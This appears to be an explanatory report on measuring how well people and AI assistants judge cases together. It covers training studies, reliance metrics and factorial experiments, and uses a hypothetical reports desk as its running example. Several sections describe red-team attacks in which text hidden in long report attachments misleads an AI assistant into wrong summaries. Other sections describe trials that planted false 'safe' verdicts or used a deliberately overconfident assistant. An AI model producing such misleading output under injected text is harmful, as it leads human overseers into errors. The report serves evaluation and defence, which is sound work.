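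Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by training raised a person's chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Their methods account for stable differences between people and for their earlier clicks. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click, or show whether the page made things worse or merely failed to help.

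The rise was about 4 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11 points when it used exactly the same ones. If people had learned to recognise the trick that had just fooled them, the rise should have been smaller when the cues were the same. Some training pages seemed to remove the effect, particularly those that appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious emails. But page designs varied by campaign and were not randomly assigned to people, so the emails or their timing may explain the difference.

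### Knowledge, behaviour and time

Training appears to improve what people know much more than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training in general. It reported effects as *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the d′ used to score discrimination. The effect on knowledge, attitudes and similar measures was large, at 1.02. The effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so it may have been zero.

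According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge and intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, and some of those relied on self-reports. A desk that quizzes its analysts after a course will therefore probably get an encouraging result whether or not they handle reports any better.

The gains can also fade. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, describes a study in which people were still better at telling real emails from fraudulent ones four months after training, but not after six. Ho and colleagues cite another in which the benefit of a single session disappeared within a month. The most vulnerable people may gain least. In a 2019 study of a healthcare organisation, also described by Cybersecurity Dive, employees who had clicked on at least five simulated phishing emails had to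 take a course but remained more likely than others to click afterwards.

### Training against bias

Analysts can also make mistakes without an attacker, for example by looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce this bias and five others that matter in intelligence work. A US intelligence research agency paid for the experiments.

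In each of two experiments, about 240 people either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The video explained three biases and how to avoid them. The game led players into biased decisions, then showed them their own errors and gave them practice problems. Participants took a test of bias before the session, immediately afterwards, and again after 8 weeks in the first experiment or 12 in the second. Their bias scores fell by these amounts:

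| | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

These effects lasted longer than those in many security studies, and they carried over to new problems. The first game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, but the test covered six. Players improved on the untaught forms about as much as on the taught ones, and two months later they still did better on both.

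Everyone received either the game or the video, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. The comparison between the two is more reliable because people were randomly assigned, although the game also took twice as long. Immediately after the session, people who had watched the video were better at naming and recognising biases, while those who had played the game generally showed less bias. Practice with feedback seems to have changed people's behaviour more than their ability to explain biases.

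Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game helped people who did not know anyone was measuring their bias. Business students in Paris played it either before or after a class exercise that seemed unrelated. In the exercise, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, students had to decide whether a racing team should compete. The case made racing look attractive, but students who compared two charts could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

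Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 25 (author's calculation). The paper's abstract says that trained students were 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but the reduction calculated from these percentages is about 19%.

Students chose their own training sessions, so the keener ones may have signed up for earlier dates. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and also compared only students who had played within three days before or after the exercise. The gap was larger in that group, 48% against 73%, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation.

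The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had played more than six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 72% of untrained students. That difference could easily be due to chance.

PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* takes the result as reassurance that the training does not make people overcorrect. A single case can't show this, because withdrawing was the right answer and a student who had only become more cautious would also have done better. A fairer test would add a second case in which the evidence favoured racing. PsyPost does note that the finding comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

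### Forecasting: training, practice and selection

Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem because events can turn out either way, and the Brier score penalises misplaced doubt as well as misplaced confidence. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues report on four years of the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events. The organisers randomly assigned some of them to a course of less than an hour on probability and common biases. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

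This is good evidence of transfer for such a short course, since the questions concerned real events that the course had not covered. People who practised more also tended to score better, but they chose how many forecasts to make, and those who were already good forecasters may have made more. The project's most famous result, the accuracy of its "superforecasters", depended partly on selection, because each year the organisers put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. A desk that copied all three methods could get much better forecasts, but it should credit the training only with the difference between people randomly assigned to training and those assigned to none.

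### Structured techniques and organised dissent

Intelligence agencies also try to improve judgment by prescribing procedures. One of these, the analysis of competing hypotheses, is meant to prevent confirmation bias. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks which evidence contradicts each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel, in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use analysis of competing hypotheses on a problem with a known statistical answer. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), found that analysts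 who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who worked as they liked.

Simple arithmetic helped more. When an analyst's probabilities for competing explanations didn't add up to 100%, Mandel and colleagues adjusted them so that they did, then averaged the analysts' answers. This cut the average error by 61% without improving any individual analyst's judgment.

A RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) is more favourable to structured techniques in general. In a modest sample of intelligence reports, those that used these techniques usually considered a wider range of outcomes. That may be useful to a policymaker, but it does not show that the conclusions were right more often.

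The evidence on organised dissent has a similar gap. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates, who disagree because it is their assigned role, with group members who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent led the others to produce more original ideas and better solutions. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for their original view. An organisation may therefore gain more by protecting staff who already disagree than by appointing a devil's advocate. These experiments mainly measured the ideas people produced during one session, so they provide little evidence on whether dissent makes anyone's later judgments more accurate.

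### Testing a course on catching AI errors

At the reports desk, part of the summer training taught analysts to notice when the AI assistant had misled them. The phishing and debiasing studies suggest testing such a course later as well as immediately, and on errors that it did not cover. Suppose the desk trains a random ten of its twenty analysts to spot summaries distorted by hidden text in a report. It then measures how many faulty summaries each group catches:

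| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, after one week | 70% | 45% |
| Hidden text, after three months | 55% | 46% |
| Invented references, after one week | 52% | 50% |

The course clearly helped analysts catch the errors it taught, at least for a week. It is uncertain whether the benefit lasted longer or extended to other errors. If each analyst judges ten faulty summaries in each test, every gap in the table has a standard error of about 7 points, and more if analysts differ widely in skill. The gaps of 9 and 2 points could both be due to chance.

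The desk should also include sound summaries, to measure false alarms, and run the tests unannounced during ordinary work. Employees at UC San Diego Health mostly closed their training pages within seconds, and an analyst with a long queue of reports may give the assistant's summary as little attention.

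## Scoring the answers people and AI produce together

A course may teach the reports desk's analysts to catch more of the assistant's errors, but the desk acts on the analysts' final decisions, which draw on both their own work and the assistant's. A score for those decisions means little unless it is compared with what the analysts and the assistant would each score alone. If together they judge 82% of reports correctly, that could be a gain over the 75% the analysts would have scored without the assistant, or a drop from the 90% the assistant would have scored without the analysts.

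### Three baselines on the same cases

Evaluators need three scores on the same cases: people alone, AI alone and both together. A gain over people alone shows that the AI helps people. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires both together to beat whichever does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that measured all three on different tasks, with the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

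| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on the hotel reviews and 9 on the birds. Only the birds showed complementarity, because on the hotel reviews people and AI together were less accurate than AI alone. Without the figures for AI alone, the hotel reviews would look like the greater success. The gain over people alone is still the right measure where the law or an organisation's rules require a person to decide.

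The baseline should also involve the same number of people as the joint answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, but the majority verdict of the five or six people who checked each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Comparing the majority verdict of five analysts using an assistant with the answer of one analyst working alone would therefore credit the assistant with accuracy gained from voting.

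Evaluators who choose the higher solo score as the baseline after seeing the results set the baseline slightly too high, because the higher of two noisy scores has often been raised by chance. If people and AI are equally accurate and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average (author's calculation). Reporting separate comparisons with people and with AI avoids this bias.

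### Whether combining people and AI usually helps

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39 worse. The average loss hides large differences:

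| Experiments | Together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People better than AI when working alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when working alone | −0.54 |

The estimated gain for creating content comes from only 34 comparisons and may be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. Accepting or rejecting a report is a decision, so the desk should not assume that its analysts and assistant complement each other. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This would explain the results for the hotel reviews and the birds, but the experiments did not test it directly.

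*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which raised the possibility that newer systems would do better. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, using experiments that were almost all different from those in their original analysis. People and AI together did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The interval for that loss, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps with the interval in the original analysis, so the loss has not clearly grown.

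Stronger models have therefore not changed the overall result in published experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for AI alone, so there is less evidence on complementarity than the number of papers suggests. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also left out work that had not yet passed peer review, so many of the experiments probably used models weaker than those of late 2026. As AI alone improves, more tasks may become like the hotel reviews.

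The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory. Jain and colleagues tested one such division. Their AI kept the sentences on which its confidence was above 0.62 and passed the other 280 to people. The people's majority verdict was right on 71.3% of those 280, whereas the AI would have been right on 60.5%. Across all the sentences, dividing the work raised accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correct verdicts.

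When people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%. This is complementarity, even though the AI was much more accurate than people overall. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. They also found that the extra evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, so a programme should measure the benefit again in each round.

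### Corrected errors and harmful switches

Comparing average scores with and without AI cannot explain why a combination does well or badly, as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out. For that, evaluators have to see when people change their minds. In an invented exercise with 200 new reports, the desk's analysts give a first answer before they see the assistant's recommendation and a final answer afterwards. The table shows all eight possible outcomes:

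| Assistant | Analyst's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 122 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 13 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 12 |

The analysts are right about 150 reports at first, the assistant is right about 160, and the final answers are right about 165. Two rates describe how the analysts use the assistant:

- **Rate of corrected errors:** of the 38 reports that only the assistant got right at first, analysts corrected their answer on 25, or 66%.
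- **Rate of harmful switches:** of the 28 reports that only the analyst got right at first, analysts switched to the wrong answer on 10, or 36%.

The gain over people alone is the number of corrected errors minus the number of harmful switches, here 25 − 10, or 15 reports. The gain over AI alone is the number of times analysts rightly kept their own answer minus the number of times they wrongly did, here 18 − 13, or 5 reports. Complementarity requires both gains to be positive. The gain over AI alone has a standard error of about 5.6 reports, so this exercise provides little evidence of complementarity, even though the joint score is the highest of the three.

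Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced these measures in a slightly different form in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They call the rate of corrected errors relative AI reliance. Their second measure, relative self-reliance, is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. It equals 1 minus the rate of harmful switches, so it is 64% at the desk. They leave out cases where the AI agrees with the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

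They used the measures to test whether explanations help. About 200 people judged 16 hotel reviews each, with an AI that the researchers had set up to be right on exactly half. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised the rate of corrected errors from 30% to 39%, a difference on the border of statistical significance. The rate of harmful switches rose from 28% to 31%, which could easily be chance. An overall accuracy score would have shown only that people did slightly better with the explanations, not where the improvement came from.

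Schemmer and colleagues' two rates also leave out the 12 reports on which the assistant confirmed the analyst's mistake, although a red team hopes to produce forgeries that fool both analyst and assistant. The rates can change even when people's use of the AI has not. If training removes the analysts' easy mistakes, the remaining wrong first answers will be on harder reports, where analysts may be less able to recognise good advice.

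Asking analysts to answer first may change how they use the assistant's advice. The desk's assistant normally reads each report before the analyst does, so the desk should also score some reports handled in that order. The rates suit an assistant that recommends accepting or rejecting a report. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this kind of measure grew out of studies in which the AI gave a single label. An analyst who reads a summary may accept one claim and doubt another, so graders have to score the claims separately.

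The meaning of a published rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice that was right or wrong at random. When an AI contradicted them, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%, but the AI was right in many of these cases. Among cases with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were about twice as high, at 8.3% and 18.2%.

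The cadets did better on both counts, but the academy's training may not be the reason, because the public had taken the test three years earlier. The cadets were no better at accepting good advice, as both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all disagreements.

### How well the team could have done

The two rates do not show how much better the analysts could have done with the same assistant. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker, who sees both answers and knows how reliable each is on each kind of case. At the desk, the analysts and the assistant disagreed on 66 reports. Suppose the assistant does badly on reports with long attachments:

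| Disagreements | Assistant right | Analyst right |
|---|---|---|
| 26 reports with long attachments | 6 | 20 |
| 40 other reports | 32 | 8 |

The ideal decision-maker would keep the analyst's answer on the reports with long attachments and follow the assistant on the others. This would give the right answer on 52 of the 66, and on 174 of all 200 reports. Always following the assistant gives 160 right answers, so combining the two could add 14, of which the analysts achieved 5.

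Guo and colleagues divide the missing 9 into two losses. The reliance loss comes from following the assistant too rarely. The analysts followed it 35 times, while the ideal decision-maker would have followed it 40 times. An ideal decision-maker limited to 35 would have got 171 reports right, 3 fewer than without the limit, so the reliance loss is 3 reports. The other 6 are the discrimination loss, which came from following the assistant on the wrong reports. The desk would gain more from teaching analysts to be wary of long attachments than from telling them to trust the assistant more.

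The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions. People and AI together beat either alone, but the researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that excessive reliance accounted for very little of the loss. The main problem was that people followed the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on it. A test like that can't show complementarity however well people use the AI, so this is worth checking before recruiting participants.

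The framework cannot show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. It also covers only choices between two answers, so it leaves out an analyst who reaches a third. The ideal score depends on how finely somebody sorts the cases. If the desk treated every report as its own kind, the ideal decision-maker would have perfect hindsight and get 188 right instead of 174. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate both a high and a low estimate of the ideal score.

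### Scoring attacked cases apart

Of the desk's 200 reports, 20 contained text that the red team had written to mislead the assistant, hidden in long attachments. Separating them from the rest changes the verdict on the team:

| Reports judged correctly | Analysts alone | Assistant alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attacked reports | 16 (80%) | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) |
| 180 other reports | 134 (74%) | 156 (87%) | 157 (87%) |
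| All 200 | 150 (75%) | 160 (80%) | 165 (82.5%) |

The team has the best overall score, but on the attacked reports the assistant halved the analysts' accuracy, and 9 of the 10 harmful switches happened there. The overall score depends on how many attacked reports the red team chose to include. The assistant raises the analysts' accuracy by about 13 points on the other reports and lowers it by 40 on the attacked ones, so they would do better without it if more than about 24% of reports were attacked. The share in this test was 10%, but real attackers could raise it once they found that the hidden text worked.

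Experiments have found that deliberately wrong advice can make professionals less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to wrong advice, not how often a real AI gives it.

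The closest experiment to the desk's work is Microsoft's trial of its own tool for sorting suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 security analysts to work with or without the tool. The tool made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Microsoft planted false verdicts. Some labelled malicious emails as safe, with a reassuring explanation that fitted the content. Analysts working alone missed 17% of these emails, while those who saw the false verdicts missed 46%. False verdicts that labelled harmless emails as malicious had no clear effect.

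The analysts had some reason to trust the tool, because the researchers told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time. That figure applies to ordinary email. Attackers who can test their messages against the tool will send the ones it calls safe, and analysts can't use the figure to judge those messages.

A change that helps on average may not help when the AI is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

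People may not learn to distrust a bad assistant through use alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI and revised their answers. By the last question, some people had an AI that had argued for the wrong answer every time. It persuaded them on that question 21% of the time if they had learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they had not. Without that feedback, an AI that had always been right was no more persuasive. The last question was the one on which each person had been least confident, so the rates would probably be lower for people working on familiar material.

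Analysts rarely learn quickly whether a real report was genuine, so their ordinary work resembles the experiment without feedback. The desk can give them some feedback by reviewing the planted cases after each round.

Seeing evidence may protect people from relying too much on AI better than seeing explanations does. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when they saw only the evidence it had found. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) varied whether an AI fact-checker was right. Their 208 participants named the underlying documents as the most useful information whether it was right or wrong. This is weaker support because it rests on what people said had helped them. At the desk, the attacker also writes the report, so analysts need some evidence from other records.

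Attacks can also undermine a system that uses the AI's confidence to divide cases between the AI and people. Jain and colleagues' method works because their AI was usually less confident when it was wrong, but their sentences came from ordinary use of Gemini. An attacker who made an assistant confidently wrong would prevent the case from reaching people who might have caught the error. A programme should therefore check the AI's calibration on attacked cases alone.

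### Costs, time and agreement

Bono's trial also shows how a combined score can hide what matters. Each analyst handled 25 emails, of which 5 were malicious. The analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so a miss cost them four times as much as a false alarm. The table uses the trial's published rates to estimate the average errors per analyst under four arrangements, and the total loss if a miss counts 4 times or 50 times as much as a false alarm (author's calculation):

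| Arrangement | Misses, of 5 | False alarms, of 20 | Loss at 4 to 1 | Loss at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 0.89 | 7.13 | 10.7 | 51.6 |
| AI alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 51.0 |
| Analysts with AI, checking every email | 0.94 | 3.20 | 7.0 | 50.2 |
| Analysts with AI, checking only emails it flags | 1.48 | 0.54 | 6.5 | 74.5 |

At 4 to 1, AI alone does best. Analysts with AI do better than analysts alone but fall short of complementarity. At 50 to 1, the first three arrangements are too close to tell apart, and checking only the flagged emails does much worse because nobody looks at the malicious emails that the AI called safe. Microsoft's product works this way, and Bono recommends the approach. Leaving aside the time saved, checking only flagged emails beats checking every email only if a miss is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

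Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security staff's views, considered a missed attack far worse than a false alarm, which someone can review and discard. An organisation should therefore set its own weights for misses and false alarms before the test, based on the harm a miss would do.

A combined score can look even better when it measures speed. With the tool at its measured accuracy on the study's emails, analysts who checked only flagged emails found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts working alone. With the planted errors and more malicious emails in the queue, they still found 3.1 times as many. Most of this gain came from not reading the emails that the tool had closed. In the scenario with planted errors, the share of malicious emails caught fell from 79% to 70%, though this drop could be chance. The F1 score, which combines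 the share of malicious emails caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.53 to 0.77 in the same scenario, but the AI alone would have scored 0.80.

Time also affects whether people correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If analysts must write a reason to reject the assistant's recommendation but can accept it with one click, the desk's rate of harmful switches partly reflects the design of its software. The desk should record and compare how long analysts spend on accepting and rejecting recommendations.

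Agreement among analysts can also mislead when they share an assistant. If five analysts work independently and each misses a certain kind of forgery 20% of the time, a majority will miss it only about 6% of the time. If all five follow the same assistant, they will always agree, and the majority will miss the forgery whenever the assistant does. The desk should measure agreement on the reports that the assistant got wrong, where a unanimous verdict may only show that the assistant misled all the analysts.

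## Separating the model's share from the people's share by experiment

Suppose that in spring the reports desk's analysts and their assistant together judged 60% of attacked reports correctly. By autumn the desk has installed a new version of the assistant and trained its analysts, and together they judge 85% of equally hard attacked reports correctly. However precisely the desk measures these two scores, it can't tell from them how much of the 25-point gain came from the new model and how much from the training. The new model might have produced the whole gain with untrained analysts, the training might have produced it with the old model, or each might have been useless without the other. To find out, the desk also needs to test untrained analysts with the new model and trained analysts with the old one.

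### The two-by-two experiment

A two-by-two experiment tests all four combinations of analyst training and model at the same time. The desk randomly picks half of the analysts to take the course now, and the other half take it after the experiment. Within each half, it randomly assigns analysts to the old or the new model. Skilled analysts are then equally likely to land in any group. Because all the groups work in the same weeks, a change in the red team or the graders affects them all.

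Every group judges sealed reports, which the trainers must not see. The red team should spend equal effort attacking each version of the model, then use both sets of attacks on every group. If it tuned its attacks only to the old model, they would probably fail more often against the new one, and the experiment would exaggerate the model's share. Graders should not know which group a decision came from.

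Expectations can also affect the result. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. The interviewees noted that people in these studies usually know whether they have an AI. The desk can hide the model version more easily, by showing both versions on the same screen without a version number. It can't hide the course from those who take it, but it can give the others an equally long course on an unrelated subject.

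Suppose the four groups judge these shares of the attacked reports correctly:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained analysts | 60% | 72% |
| Trained analysts | 68% | 85% |

The new model alone adds 12 points and training alone adds 8. If these effects simply added up, trained analysts with the new model would score 80%. They score 85%, and the extra 5 points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both the model and the people have changed:

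interaction = 85 − 72 − 68 + 60 = 5

The interaction might arise because the new model lists the records it has checked and the course taught analysts to look up such records. It would be negative if the new model and the trained analysts mostly caught the same forgeries.

The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose training removed a fifth of all errors with either model. The error rate would fall from 40% to 32% with the old model and from 28% to 22.4% with the new one. Training would have the same relative effect with both models, but the interaction would be −2.4 percentage points. The desk should choose its scale before it sees the results.

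A trial that varies only one factor can be hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on biology laboratory tasks. A random half could use AI and the rest had only the internet. AI made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. The trial measured the combined effect of the models' capability and the participants' skill in using them, and 40% of participants never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. The result could reflect weak models, unskilled users or both. Training a random half of each group would have helped tell these explanations apart.

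### Dividing the interaction

The experiment measures the interaction but does not show whom to credit for it. One approach is to imagine the changes arriving one after the other, and to credit each with what it added at the time:

| Order | Model's share | Training's share |
|---|---|---|
| New model first, then training | 12 | 13 |
| Training first, then new model | 17 | 8 |

The shares add up to 25 in both orders, but training gets more than half the credit in one order and less than a third in the other. A company that sells models and a company that sells courses could each choose the order that favours its product without misreporting any score.

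The Shapley division, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953, averages each share over the possible orders:

- Model: (12 + 17) / 2 = 14.5 points
- Training: (8 + 13) / 2 = 10.5 points

The same figures follow from a few fairness rules. Of the 25-point gain, 12 points need only the new model, 8 need only the training and 5 need both. A change should get no credit for a part of the gain it didn't contribute to, so the model gets the 12 points and the training gets the 8. Losing either change would remove the remaining 5 points, so the two changes share them equally, with 2.5 each.

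The equal split is a convention. Someone could instead divide the 5 points in proportion to cost. If the new model cost three times as much as the training, the model would get 3.75 of the points, for a total of 15.75, and the training would get 1.25, for a total of 9.25. Both divisions fit the same four scores, so a larger experiment would make those scores more precise but give no reason to prefer either division.

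Most decisions don't require dividing the gain between the model and the people. If the desk has the new model and is deciding whether to train its next recruits, the relevant figure is the 13 points that training adds. If it is deciding whether trained analysts could go back to a cheaper old model, the relevant figure is the 17 points they would lose. These add up to 30, more than the whole gain, because both include the interaction between the model and the training. The desk should publish all four scores, and add the Shapley figures only if it has to divide something, such as a bonus.

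### A published two-by-two

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the order can matter. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the stronger DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote the descriptions. People using DALL-E 3 without the software wrote prompts 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2 did.

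The researchers then ran the prompts from these two groups on both models. They measured how similar the images were to the target, and the table shows the gains over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues credit 51% of the improvement to the model and the rest to people adapting their prompts, which assumes that the model changes first. If the prompts change first, the model gets 88% and people get 12%. The Shapley division, which averages the two orders, gives the model 70% and people 30% (author's calculation). The gain of 0.0020 from using new prompts with the old model could easily be chance, so nearly all of the people's contribution depends on having the better model.

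Putting the model first makes sense because people can adapt only to a model they have. The 49% is the share of the gain that users would miss if they kept writing prompts as before. It does not mean that people and the model contributed equally in any more general sense.

The automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often by adding details the user did not want. A developer who adds such a feature between rounds can undo part of what people have learned, and a before-and-after comparison may then make those people look worse.

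### Good advice and poor advice

People may do better with a new model for reasons other than the quality of its advice. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) examined this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* by asking 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model, instructed not to make forecasts.

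The deliberately poor assistant was much less accurate when the researchers asked it for forecasts directly. Its estimate for the migrants was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Yet the people who used the poor assistant made errors 28% smaller than the control group's, and those who used the good one made errors 24% smaller. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

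One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result. Some people may have confused that power with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The poor assistant's users gave much higher forecasts, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, errors were 41% smaller with the good assistant and 29% smaller with the poor one, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers decided to leave it out only after seeing the results.

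Even without the Bitcoin question, an assistant designed to give bad advice gave people about 70% of the benefit that the good assistant did. If the experiment had compared only the good assistant with the control group, all of the benefit would have seemed to come from good advice. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model may itself have helped people think. The experiment can't confirm this, because the control group's model was both weaker and unwilling to forecast. It also can't show that poor advice is better than none, because every group had some kind of AI. In Bono's trial, false verdicts more than doubled the share of malicious emails that security analysts missed.

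The desk could add a group whose assistant looks like the new model but gives recommendations of known poor quality. If these analysts improved as much as those with the real new model, the improvement would probably come from something other than better recommendations, such as reading the reports more slowly. The desk should do this only with test reports, so that nobody acts on the bad advice.

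### Measured and believed gains

People can be badly wrong about how much a new model helped them, so asking analysts is less reliable than running an experiment, though much cheaper. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

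The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts were also wrong, predicting that AI would cut the time by almost 40%. The slowdown is no guide to current AI, which is far better than the tools of early 2025. But the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is still a good reason not to use questionnaires to divide credit between people and the model.

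*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's later attempt to update the result. From August 2025, METR recruited 57 programmers, including 10 from the first trial. Those 10 took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing people and tasks are probably those AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably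 larger than its estimates. The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

Analysts who have to go back to an old assistant may put off hard reports or drop out. The desk can reduce this by choosing the reports itself. It should also count every analyst in the group they were assigned by lot, even if they break the rules, and state how many reports each group left unfinished.

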